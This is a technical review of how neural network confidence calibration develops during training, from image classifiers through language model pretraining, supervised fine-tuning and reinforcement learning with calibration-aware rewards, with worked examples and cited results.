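A β below 1 lowers the model's confidence and a β above 1 raises it (the "temperature" is 1/β). The most probable class stays the most probable, so accuracy doesn't change. In a problem with two classes, β = 0.5 turns a confidence of 0.9 into 0.75. It also turns 0.6 into 0.55, which would be a mistake if 0.6 was already right, as in the example above. A single β can therefore correct general overconfidence but not every pattern of error.

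After each epoch, the program finds the β that gives the lowest loss on the held-out images and records that loss as the estimate of refinement error. When training ends, the engineer keeps the checkpoint with the lowest recorded loss and applies its β. The table compares this rule with ordinary early stopping for ResNet-18. The figures are averages over ten runs with weight decay, measured on test images after temperature scaling. CIFAR-100 is a similar dataset with 100 classes.

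| Dataset | Checkpoint chosen by | Cross-entropy | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Loss | 0.161 | 94.6% | 0.006 |
| CIFAR-10 | Loss after scaling | 0.154 | 95.1% | 0.007 |
| CIFAR-100 | Loss | 1.015 | 73.2% | 0.019 |
| CIFAR-100 | Loss after scaling | 0.983 | 73.0% | 0.016 |

The gains in loss are modest, and there was almost none on a third dataset, of house numbers. On CIFAR-10, choosing the checkpoint by plain accuracy did nearly as well, with a loss of 0.155. The ECE column is more informative about self-assessment, and it shows that the two rules gave almost equally good calibration once the scores were rescaled.

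The method also needs enough held-out data. On 196 tabular datasets, its advantage became clear only at around 10,000 examples, of which 1,600 were held out. Calibration also does not always peak before refinement. In a mathematical analysis of logistic regression (a classifier with a single layer of weights), Berta and colleagues found that calibration usually peaks first when most input features are about equally informative, but refinement can peak first when only a few features are informative.

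### Why confidence keeps rising

Overconfidence late in training follows from the loss function. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, training can still lower the loss by making the network more confident, most simply by scaling up its final scores.

Suppose a two-class model gets every training image right with a confidence of 0.88. On test images it has the same confidence but is right 90% of the time. Further training doubles its scores, then doubles them again, without changing any of its answers.

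| Scale of scores | Confidence | Training loss | Test loss | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Test accuracy stays at 90% throughout training, while the training loss falls almost to zero, the test loss more than doubles, and the expected calibration error (ECE) approaches the 10% error rate. Guo and colleagues noticed in 2017 that test loss starts to rise earlier in training than test error does, and this is how test loss can rise while test error stays the same.

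Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, proved a version of this for logistic regression with noisy labels and more parameters than examples. In this setting, some boundary always classifies every training example correctly. Gradient descent, the basic method of adjusting weights, gradually settles on the direction of such a boundary, while the length of the weight vector grows without limit. If training stops at the right moment, the model's probabilities approach the true ones as the dataset grows, but if it never stops, a constant calibration error remains. The theorem doesn't show how to find the right moment in practice, because it depends on the true weights, which are unknown.

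Berta and colleagues analyze the geometry of a simplified case in which each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points. The direction of the weight vector determines both accuracy and refinement error. Its length determines how confident the model is, and the model is calibrated when the length matches how well the direction separates the classes. The model is underconfident if the vector is too short and overconfident if it is too long. Nothing in training keeps the length at the matching value, but temperature scaling rescales the vector afterwards, which removes the calibration error entirely in this case.

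### Training data and test data

An older result links the onset of overconfidence to something engineers already monitor. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, started from an inequality that is always true:

test ECE ≤ training ECE + | test ECE − training ECE |

In their experiments, training ECE stayed close to zero throughout training, even while the network still made many mistakes on its training images. The difference between test and training ECE was no larger than the difference between test and training error. Test ECE should therefore be at most about the gap between the two error rates, or about 0.08 for a checkpoint with 2% error on its training images and 10% on new ones.

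Their clearest example is a vision transformer (an image network built like a language model) trained on 10,000 images to tell cars from trucks. Test ECE fell along with test error until about batch 608, when the network was well calibrated although its test error was still above 20%. By batch 992 it made most of its predictions with a confidence of 0.9 or more and had begun to be overconfident. By batch 4,032 its training error and training ECE were near zero, but its test ECE had risen almost to its test error, as in the last row of the table above.

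Carrell and colleagues also trained models on fresh images in every epoch, so the models had no chance to memorise them, and their test ECE stayed at or below 0.05. This contrast partly explains why language models in pretraining behave differently from classifiers. As *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) points out, language model developers stop training before the test loss rises, while classifier developers watch accuracy and often continue past that point.

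The ceiling is a useful warning but a poor estimate of the actual ECE, which can be well below it. Carrell and colleagues also say that neither regularity holds universally. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) later reported an exception to the one about training data, in which a small network's training ECE on CIFAR-10 started low, rose, and fell again.

This rise and fall closely tracked the sharpness of the loss, which is how steeply the loss curves upward when the weights move in the most sensitive direction. The correlation between training ECE and sharpness over the course of a run averaged between 0.63 and 0.92, depending on the optimizer. Morosini and colleagues trace both quantities to the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If every training answer is right and there are K classes, they prove that

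Q / K ≤ training ECE ≤ (K − 1) × Q, where Q is the average of exp(−margin)

With ten classes and a margin of 3 on every image, the training ECE could be from 0.005 to 0.45. With a margin of 8, it can't exceed about 0.003. Growing margins therefore force the training ECE towards zero. They also limit the sharpness, as long as the scores don't become too sensitive to changes in the weights.

The argument doesn't hold for test data. A wrong answer has a negative margin, and one with a margin of −3 adds about 20 to the sum behind Q, so a few such answers make the upper bound useless. Training doesn't push these margins up, because it never uses the test images. For three of the five optimizers, test ECE still followed sharpness closely, with correlations of 0.96 or more. But the correlation was only 0.15 for AdamW, a very common optimizer, and −0.10 for the newer Muon. Classifiers trained with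 Muon had unusually large margins on the training images and a training ECE near zero, but were badly overconfident on new images. Good calibration on the training set is therefore not evidence of good calibration on other data.

Morosini and colleagues then changed the loss to also reward margins that persist under small changes to the image. On ResNet-20, a deeper network, this reduced test ECE from 0.065 to 0.019 for Muon and from 0.081 to 0.056 for plain stochastic gradient descent, without lowering accuracy. For an optimizer already designed to find flat regions of the loss, ECE fell from 0.020 to 0.017, which is less than the variation between runs. All of these experiments used small image networks, and the bounds are too loose to predict an actual ECE.

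### An early checkpoint as a reference

If a network is better calibrated partway through training than at the end, engineers could use the earlier checkpoint to limit how much calibration worsens later. Xie, Tang and colleagues (October 2026) built a training method on this idea in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*. They compared three checkpoints from a 200-epoch run of ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose from each checkpoint to the next, but ECE was highest at epoch 40, lowest at epoch 60 and in between at epoch 200. At epoch 60 the network still had low confidence on many images near the boundaries between classes, and by epoch 200 it had low confidence on almost none of them.

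The method first trains a network normally, picks a well-calibrated early epoch with the help of held-out data, and freezes a copy of the network at that point. The main training then uses a loss with three parts:

loss = cross-entropy + α × (distance from early predictions) + β′ × (distance from prototype predictions)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The early predictions are the frozen copy's probabilities for the same image. For the prototype predictions, the program averages the frozen copy's internal features over all the images of a class, giving more weight to images where the copy assigned the correct class a high probability. It then turns an image's similarity to each class average into a probability. The weights α and β′ lie between 0.1 and 0.3.

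Adding the early predictions to the loss holds the network's confidence down. With cross-entropy alone, the loss on a training image is lowest when the correct class has a probability of 1. With the early predictions added at α = 0.2, the loss is lowest at a probability of (1 + 0.2q) / 1.2, where q is the probability that the early copy gave to the correct class. This is 0.95 if q was 0.7, and 0.998 if q was 0.99. The network can still become very confident about images that were easy early on, but becoming equally confident about the hard ones raises the loss.

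| Dataset | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, early reference | ECE, late reference | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, early reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.36% | 0.54% | 2.14% | 94.57% | 94.63% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.19% | 1.28% | 6.24% | 76.75% | 77.66% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 5.54% | 1.38% | 3.63% | 64.45% | 65.31% |

The late-reference column is the most convincing evidence that the early checkpoint contains something useful. When Xie and colleagues applied the same method with a more accurate but worse calibrated copy from later in training, much of the improvement disappeared. Accuracy was slightly lower with the early reference than with the late one.

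Xie and colleagues tested their method against 12 others on these datasets, but not against temperature scaling, an obvious alternative that needs little computation. Berta and colleagues' temperature-scaled ResNet-18 had an ECE of 0.6% to 0.7% on CIFAR-10 and 1.6% to 1.9% on CIFAR-100. The networks and procedures differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the gain is available without a new training method. Xie and colleagues argue that corrections of this kind do poorly when the data change. Their method did have a lower ECE than most of its competitors on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images, but temperature scaling was not tested there either.

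### How early is early?

Calibration is best somewhere in the middle of a training run. Of the three ResNet-50 snapshots, the earliest was the worst calibrated. The ECE of the vision transformer trained on cars and trucks also fell before it rose.

At the start of training, a network's confidence depends on how it was set up and has little to do with its competence. Cheon and Paik (2024), in *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, found that untrained networks with random weights tend to be far too confident. Training them briefly on pure noise, before any real data, lowered their confidence to about chance level. But Morosini and colleagues' small network had a low expected calibration error (ECE) at the start, so not every network starts out poorly calibrated.

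Networks can also be underconfident early in training. *ProSelfLC* (2022) studied networks trained on data in which some labels were deliberately wrong. Before the networks began to memorise the wrong labels, their accuracy was well above their confidence, and the gap was larger with 40% wrong labels than with 20%. This makes sense because a network trained on many mislabelled cats would learn to be less confident about cats, even when it classifies an image correctly.

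The window of good calibration comes at different points in training for different models. *Certainty-Validity* (2026), a small study of a film-review classifier, found the best calibration at epoch 1 out of ten. Accuracy peaked at 87.0% at epoch 5 and was still 86.3% at epoch 9, so accuracy alone would have given little sign that calibration had worsened. Xie and colleagues took their reference from epoch 5 for an image network that started from pretrained weights, and from either the pretrained model itself or the first 5 to 15 steps of fine-tuning for language models. A network reaches the window sooner if it starts with useful features or learns an easy task.

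The training schedule probably matters too. In the ResNet-50 runs, calibration was best at epoch 60, when the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) first dropped, to a fifth of its previous value. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, the chosen reference epoch was 40, which was also when the learning rate first dropped. What looks like a natural stage of learning may therefore be partly an effect of the schedule. Berta and colleagues also observed that the schedule and the strength of weight decay change how calibration error develops.

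A similar split between ranking and calibration occurs outside classification. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) examined networks that predict properties of groups of atoms and estimate their own uncertainty. On unfamiliar kinds of material, the ranking of predictions by uncertainty improved and then levelled off during training, while the calibration of the aleatoric uncertainty got much worse. It worsened faster after pretraining on less accurate data, with one measure of calibration error reaching about 80 within 100 epochs, compared with about 14 after 300 epochs without pretraining. The calibration of the epistemic uncertainty ended close to where it had started or better.

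Most of the calibration error that appears late in training can probably be corrected, at least for data like the training data. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 image models in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* and concluded that a large part of miscalibration is usually an average excess or lack of confidence, which temperature scaling corrects. Longer pretraining made models more accurate but somewhat worse calibrated. Some types of network were still better calibrated than others after scaling.

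### If the run stops here

If a training run is interrupted, how useful the confidence scores are depends on how far training had got. A checkpoint from the first epochs may be overconfident or underconfident, and an engineer can't tell which from the training log alone. A few hundred labelled images that the network hasn't trained on are enough to check its average confidence roughly, and a fitted β can correct that average. But β can't reduce the refinement error, so resuming the run usually helps more than correcting the scores.

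A checkpoint from the middle window is somewhat less accurate, but its confidence can be used without correction. A late checkpoint gives the best answers of the run, but its confidence needs correcting first. Suppose a clinic sends a doctor every scan on which the classifier's confidence is below 0.9. At a late checkpoint, confidence on many of the doubtful scans will have risen above 0.9, so the doctor will see fewer of the mistakes. The clinic can fit β on recent labelled scans or raise the threshold until enough of the mistakes fall below it. Raising the threshold works only if mistakes still tend to have lower confidence than correct answers, which is why refinement is the better property to preserve during training.

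Either repair is specific to one set of weights and one kind of data. If training resumes, the engineer has to fit β again at the next stop. An engineer with no labelled data to spare might prefer an older checkpoint, from before test error diverged from training error, but has no direct way to find it because measuring test error also requires labels.

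## Why can a language model be calibrated early in pretraining?

A language model in pretraining is a classifier that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every position in a text. But its calibration develops differently from an image classifier's. Its confidence in the next token becomes accurate within a small fraction of the run and mostly stays accurate, even though the model still has most of its learning to do. This is possible because calibration requires much less than knowledge does, and because the pretraining loss penalises misplaced confidence from the first step.

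### The Pythia checkpoints

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023), Zhu, Xu and colleagues measured calibration throughout a pretraining run. They used Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, all trained on the same text in the same order. They tested the 1.4-billion-weight model at steps 256 and 512, then at widening intervals up to the last step, 143,000. The full run covers about 300 billion tokens, so the earliest checkpoint had trained on only about half a billion tokens.

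The model predicted the next token at random positions in held-out text, predicted the first token of names and other entities in Wikipedia text (a test of factual knowledge), and answered MMLU questions with lettered options.

| Task | Accuracy during training | ECE during training |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | Rises throughout | Falls very early, then stays low |
| First token of an entity | Almost zero before step 1,000, then rises | Very poor before step 1,000, then improves |
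| MMLU | Barely rises above chance | Mostly falls, but rises at the last checkpoint |

Zhu and colleagues concluded from the next-token results that an undertrained model can be well calibrated. Calibration does take some training, though. On the factual task, the model was almost never right before step 1,000, however confident it was.

The MMLU results are weak evidence of self-knowledge, since a model that only guesses is calibrated once its confidence falls to about 25%. Zhu and colleagues found something similar when they compared models of different sizes that all scored near chance. The larger models had lower ECE because their confidence fell in a lower and narrower range. The researchers suggest that larger models are more aware of their own limits, but learning to spread probability evenly over the answer letters would produce the same result.

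They also hypothesize that the rise in ECE at the last checkpoint was a sign of overfitting. Newer measurements make general overfitting less likely. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) tested the final checkpoints of ten Pythia models and 13 Qwen models on web text from August 2026, which the models are unlikely to have trained on. Next-token ECE was between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points for all 23. The rise may just be noise, since it is a single reading on a test where the model is guessing.

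Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also trained their own small models, which predict text one byte at a time, on budgets from 25 to 283 bytes per weight. They fitted a correction that used a model's predictions but not the text, and measured how much it lowered the loss on held-out text. The gain was always below 1% of the loss that a perfect predictor could have removed, and it showed no consistent trend as the training budget grew. For the largest model, with 170 million weights, the gain was 0.08% at the smallest budget and 0.02% at the largest.

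Each budget had its own run with its own learning-rate decay, so the models came from short completed runs rather than from partway through longer ones. They could also still have miscalibration that this correction can't fix, even though the gain from it was small. But the study also tested open models called DataDecide, including several checkpoints from before the scheduled end of their runs. A simpler correction, which adjusted the top token's probability with two fitted numbers, lowered these models' loss by less than 0.01%.

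A model still has to learn to be calibrated on tokens. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on sentences from artificial grammars and found that its next-token expected calibration error (ECE) fell during pretraining.

### Calibrated without knowing much

Suppose that "the" is the most common token in a text collection and makes up 5% of it. A model that always predicts the overall token frequencies gives "the" a probability of 5% at every position. That prediction is right 5% of the time, so the model is perfectly calibrated even though it ignores the context. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use this kind of model to show that calibration guarantees little.

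Now suppose the model learns that "the" follows "of" 30% of the time. Its confidence after "of" rises to 30%, and so does its accuracy there. Every regularity the model learns this way moves confidence and accuracy together. ECE can therefore stay flat while accuracy rises, as it did for Pythia.

The loss of a calibrated model has a simple form:

average loss = average of −Σ q(token) × ln q(token)

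The entropy of a model's next-token probabilities is the loss one would expect if those probabilities were true. A checkpoint is overconfident if its measured loss is well above its average entropy, and underconfident if its loss is well below it. This comparison requires only ordinary text, not graded answers. Similar values don't prove that the model is calibrated, though, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

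### From tokens to answers

People usually want to know how likely an answer is to be right, but different wordings of the same answer split the probability between them. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a paper by researchers at Apple, deals with this by grouping answers by meaning and defining a semantic confidence:

semantic confidence = the largest total probability of any group of answers with the same meaning

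The researchers sample 50 answers to a question, use another language model to group those that mean the same, and take the largest group's share as the confidence. If 35 of 50 answers about the capital of France mean "Paris", the confidence is 0.7. The model is semantically calibrated if, among all questions with a confidence of 0.7, the most common answer is right 70% of the time. Other researchers call this kind of sampling-based confidence self-consistency.

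Self-consistency also works on pretraining checkpoints because it doesn't require the model to follow instructions. Wang and colleagues used a version of it on Olmo 3 and on Marin, another open model. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model's accuracy rose from 51.9% after a tenth of pretraining to 65.6% at the end. For its checkpoints from 40% of pretraining onwards, self-consistency had an AUC of 0.88 and a Brier score of 0.140. A constant confidence equal to the average accuracy would have had a Brier score of about 0.23, so the sampled answers gave substantial information about which answers were right.

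They also found that a correction curve fitted to answers from the first 30% of pretraining left negligible expected calibration error on later checkpoints. The relation between self-consistency and accuracy must therefore have changed little, on average, over most of the run.

### The improvement that miscalibration leaves open

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* proposes that pretraining can produce calibrated answers without explicitly targeting them, because a simple change could lower a miscalibrated model's loss, and training tends to make simple changes.

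Take a model that is right only 60% of the time on questions where its semantic confidence is 70%. It could multiply the probability of every answer in the largest group by 9/14 and rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to 1 again. The largest group would go from 0.7 to 0.45 before rescaling and the rest would stay at 0.3, so after rescaling the group has 0.6. The relevant part of the average loss is

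before: −0.6 × ln 0.7 − 0.4 × ln 0.3 = 0.696
after: −0.6 × ln 0.6 − 0.4 × ln 0.4 = 0.673

The change gains about 0.023 per question without adding any knowledge of the answers. If the gap were 5 points instead of 10 (70% confidence and 65% accuracy), the gain would be only about 0.006. The pressure towards calibration therefore weakens quickly as the gap closes, and small errors can easily remain.

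A model is locally loss-optimal if no change from some chosen family would lower its loss. Here, the family contains every rule of the form "when semantic confidence is at this level, raise or lower the probability of the largest group by this much". The full argument has three steps, some better supported than others.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| A model is semantically calibrated exactly when no rule in this family would lower its loss | Proved, including a version for models that are only nearly calibrated |
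| Pretraining leaves almost no improvement that the model could easily learn | Assumed, with a proof of a weaker, related result |
| The rules are easy to learn if the model can predict its own distribution of answers | Conjectured, with a proof that a small addition to the model could carry them out |

The last claim matters because a language model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely as an answer, it has to adjust its very first token, before it has settled on a wording. If c is the factor applied to the largest group (9/14 in the example), the adjusted probability of a token is proportional to

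old probability × (1 − g + c × g)

where g is the probability that an answer continuing with this token will end up in the largest group. An opening that always leads to "Paris" has g = 1, and its probability shrinks by the full factor of 9/14. An opening that never does has g = 0 and keeps its old weight. The adjustment is easy for a model that has g available at every point, but a model that can't tell where its own answer is heading can't make it. The model doesn't need to know which answer is correct, only which answers it is likely to give.

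The proof shows that such an adjustment can exist in a slightly larger model, but not that gradient descent will find it, so the claim remains a conjecture.

### Tests of the explanation

The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. This prediction doesn't cover models after reinforcement learning or preference tuning, because those methods don't use the pretraining loss. It also doesn't cover answers reached through step-by-step reasoning, because a model often can't predict its final answer before it has done the reasoning.

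The researchers checked this in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions, and asked for answers as a single word or phrase, as a full sentence or, for mathematics, with step-by-step reasoning. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered with a word, phrase or full sentence, without step-by-step reasoning. Calibration error was unrelated to accuracy, and even models with fewer than a billion weights were well calibrated. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version that also had preference tuning.

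Step-by-step reasoning improved base models' answers on mathematics but made the models underconfident. Suppose 20 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 30 are spread over many different wrong ones. The most common answer is correct, but the model's confidence, measured as the share of attempts that gave that answer, is only 0.4. If this happens on most questions, accuracy is far above confidence.

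To test the self-prediction condition more directly, the researchers trained small add-ons for five Qwen base models to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of answers each model would give. They did this on GSM8K for all three answer styles. Where the add-on predicted well, the original model also tended to be well calibrated. Prediction and calibration were both worst when models reasoned step by step and when the smallest model answered in full sentences. This agrees with the theory, but the evidence covers only 15 combinations of model and answer style, from one model family and one dataset.

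All these models had finished pretraining, so applying the explanation to early checkpoints is an extrapolation. Small, inaccurate models were still well calibrated, which supports the extrapolation by showing that high accuracy isn't necessary. But the smallest Qwen model had trouble with full sentences, which suggests that a very early checkpoint might be calibrated on single tokens and short answers before it is calibrated on longer ones. A mid-run checkpoint may also have had less chance than a finished model to make the easy improvements.

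### Confident errors about unfamiliar people

The argument also covers only questions that resemble the training text. For example, its proponents expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common human misconceptions. A study of how models learn facts shows another case where a model's confidence can be wrong, and when in training this starts.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models, with 44 million weights by default, on biographies of invented people. Each person has a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. No attribute can be inferred from another, so a model can predict an attribute reliably only if it has learned it. The tests asked about each person using sentence patterns that did not appear in that person's training biographies, so a model could not succeed by memorising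 whole sentences.

Learning went through three phases. The models first learned how common each attribute value was in the population, for instance which employers had the most staff. Their loss then plateaued at the entropy of those frequencies, the lowest loss possible without knowing anything about individuals. The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people in the dataset. Finally, the models began to link names to attributes, and accuracy rose.

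During the stall, the models developed attention patterns (the links through which one part of a text influences the prediction of another) that connected a person's name to the attribute in question. When the researchers gave a new model the patterns from a later checkpoint, the stall disappeared.

A model in the stalled phase is like the one that always predicts token frequencies. It assigns each employer a probability equal to the share of people who work there, so it can be well calibrated even though it has learned nothing about any particular person. It is also well calibrated on people who were not in its training data.

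This changed shortly after the stall ended. Zucchet and colleagues tested the models on 16,000 people who were not in the training data, and the loss rose above the level reached by predicting from frequencies alone. Suppose there are 100 equally common employers. A model with no information about a person does best by giving each one 1%, for a loss of ln 100, or 4.6. If it instead puts 50% on one employer and spreads the rest evenly, but that employer is right only 1% of the time, the average loss is 5.2.

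Learning about some people therefore made the model overconfident about others. Its confidence was still lower for unfamiliar people than for familiar ones, so confidence still gave some information about which facts the model had learned. A threshold on confidence could catch some errors, even though the probabilities were wrong.

Good average calibration can hide large errors on some kinds of questions. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, each with a confidence of 0.7. Of these, 900 concern familiar people, and 693 of them (77%) are right. The other 100 concern unfamiliar people, and only 7 are right. Overall, 700 answers are right, which matches the stated confidence, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But a user who asks only about unfamiliar people would get wrong answers 93% of the time, when the stated confidence implies 30%.

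*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* extends the theory in a way that helps explain when this can happen. If a model can easily tell two kinds of question apart, and both are common enough in training, it should become calibrated on each separately, because correcting its confidence on each would lower the loss. Questions about the unfamiliar people fail the second condition. None of those people appeared in training, so lowering confidence on their names would not have lowered the training loss.

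The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because ordinary pretraining text keeps introducing new names, which should reward some caution. But Zucchet and colleagues got similar results when they added new people to the population during training, so new people may not be enough to prevent the problem.

### One pass or many

Language models see most of their pretraining text only once, whereas image classifiers see the same images many times. This plausibly explains why their calibration differs. Exaggerated confidence lowers the loss on examples that a network has already learned but raises it on new ones. In a single-pass run every batch is new, so exaggerated confidence raises the loss and training pushes the confidence back down.

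Several findings fit this account. Image models trained on fresh images in every epoch kept a low expected calibration error (ECE), and the byte-level models of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues showed no consistent loss of calibration with larger budgets. The theory of local loss optimality also suggests that a model should be calibrated as long as training keeps lowering its loss on new text.

The evidence is still indirect, because none of these language-model studies varied only the number of passes over the same text. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* instead emphasizes that developers of language models stop training before the test loss rises. The two explanations are hard to separate with a single pass, because the model has little opportunity to overfit. Their predictions would differ for a model that repeats its text several times but stops training while the test loss is still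 falling. If the stopping rule is what matters, that model should remain well calibrated.

The tasks also differ in that an image classifier can get every training example right, while a language model cannot predict every token because ordinary text often has several reasonable continuations. Raising its confidence past a certain point therefore increases its loss. Zhu and colleagues similarly suggest that Pythia models of all sizes are well calibrated at next-token prediction because the training text is too large and varied for a model to become overconfident easily.

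A model can also become overconfident when it trains on new text that repeats the same facts. Zucchet and colleagues never repeated a biography, but they kept describing the same people in different words, and their models became overconfident about everyone else.

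## What do fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do to a model's confidence?

After pretraining, a language model's confidence usually roughly matches its accuracy if it answers directly, but post-training often breaks this match. Fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning affect confidence differently, so how well a partly trained model's confidence matches its accuracy depends on how far post-training has gone.

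### Fine-tuning on example responses

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, but on a much smaller dataset that developers often train on several times. This can make a model overconfident, as happens with image classifiers.

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured how fine-tuning affects 12 confidence scores, most of them computed from token probabilities or agreement between sampled answers. It fine-tuned six models on three tasks: translating English into Afrikaans, answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) and solving school arithmetic problems (GSM8K).

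A translation can be partly right, so the study used the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which works with any measure of quality. An evaluator discards outputs one by one, starting with the least confident, and records the average quality of those that remain. With A as the area under the resulting curve,

PRR = (A by confidence − A at random) / (A in the ideal order − A at random)

An evaluator has four answers that are, from least to most confident, wrong, right, wrong and right. As the evaluator discards the least confident answer each time, the share of right answers among those left goes from 1/2 to 2/3, 1/2 and 1, which averages 0.67. A random order would average 0.5 and the ideal order 0.79, so this order achieves 0.57 of the possible gain over random, and that fraction is the PRR. A PRR of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance.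 The paper calls this calibration, but PRR measures discrimination, because it depends on the order of the confidence scores and not on their values.

The study compared models before tuning, after one epoch, and after full tuning, which ended when results on held-out data stopped improving. The table shows one score, the beam ratio, which measures how much more probable the model's best candidate answer is than a lower-ranked one.

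| Model, on SQuAD | PRR before tuning | After one epoch | After full tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

The same score on the same task improved steadily in one model, got worse in another, and rose and then fell in the third. The individual figures are uncertain, though, because the paper's summary lists different amounts for some of these changes and almost no change for Flan-T5.

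PRR could also drop by as much as 0.290 from one epoch to the next. The beam ratio's largest drop was 0.279 when Qwen 2.5 14B learned to translate, but only 0.018 when Flan-T5 learned arithmetic. These are the worst changes in runs of ten epochs, so they partly reflect noise. The best score can also change during training. For Qwen's translations, the beam ratio did well in the first epochs, but the total probability of the candidates ranked outputs better later.

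Tuning lowered PRR in 112 of 216 combinations of model, task and score, and raised it in 104. These counts are a poor measure of how often tuning does harm, because some scores, such as entropy, are higher when the model is less confident, and the study did not reverse them. For BART on SQuAD, PRR rose by 0.626 for average token probability but fell by 0.638 for average token entropy, so the same improvement counts as both a gain and a loss.

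The study also suggests why confidence can become less related to quality. The probability of most outputs rose with more epochs, whether or not the outputs got better. On SQuAD, BART's confidence rose in 55% of comparisons between neighbouring epochs, but the answer improved in only 9.5%. An output's probability may be high partly because the output resembles the fine-tuning data. An engineer who stops fine-tuning early therefore has to test the confidence score on that checkpoint, even if the score worked well an epoch earlier.

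### Why a reward for correct answers encourages guessing

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a response gets a reward of 1 if a checker accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly. A guess has an expected reward of 0.1 and "I don't know" has a reward of 0, so guessing is better, as it would be for any chance above zero. If a wrong answer got a reward of −1 instead, the guess would have an expected reward of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and answering would be better than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right was above 50%.

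A reward for correctness also does not depend on the model's stated confidence. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, whether the model calls the answer certain or doubtful. Unlike the pretraining loss, this reward therefore does not penalise misplaced confidence.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, explain why confidence tends to rise. The expected reward on a question is the total probability of all correct responses, so a model can maximise it by putting all its probability on one correct response. Spreading the probability over several correct responses earns just as much, but the reward does nothing to preserve that spread. They therefore go too far in concluding from their proof that every optimum puts all the probability on one response.

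### Confidence over a reinforcement-learning run

Ma and colleagues tracked Qwen3-8B while it trained on mathematics problems, having it answer each problem from a 2024 competition eight times. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Overconfidence, measured by a version of expected calibration error (ECE) that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The model was already badly overconfident before this training, and the training made it moderately worse. The competition has only 30 problems, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than the exact figures.

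They used this measure because ordinary ECE can fall during training simply because accuracy rises. A model that is always 100% confident has an ECE equal to its error rate, so learning to solve more problems lowers its ECE even if its confidence never changes.

Reinforcement learning could in principle favour responses with more moderate confidence, but only if the model produces some. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) drew 64 responses per question from a base model and checked how often the model gave its final decision a probability above 0.99. The paper concludes that the responses varied too little in confidence to include well-calibrated ones that reinforcement learning could reinforce. In its experiments, reinforcement learning improved accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning did, but fine-tuning gave much better calibration, even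 on unfamiliar data.

Training can also reinforce mistakes. *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026) reports that, during training, models accumulate wrong lines of reasoning to which they assign a high probability. It proposes penalizing these errors more than other wrong answers.

### Adding confidence to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that the stated confidence matters. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model reason, give an answer, analyse its doubts and state a confidence q. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

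reward = y − (q − y)²

The second term is the Brier score. If an answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, and that maximum is p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right.

| Chance of being right | Stated confidence | Expected reward, correctness only | Expected reward, RLCR |
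|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 60% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 |

Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model could get the highest possible reward by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence. If cross-entropy replaced the Brier score, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being correct would have an expected reward of 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

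Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen base model with 7 billion weights on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They then tested it on held-out HotpotQA questions and six other datasets.

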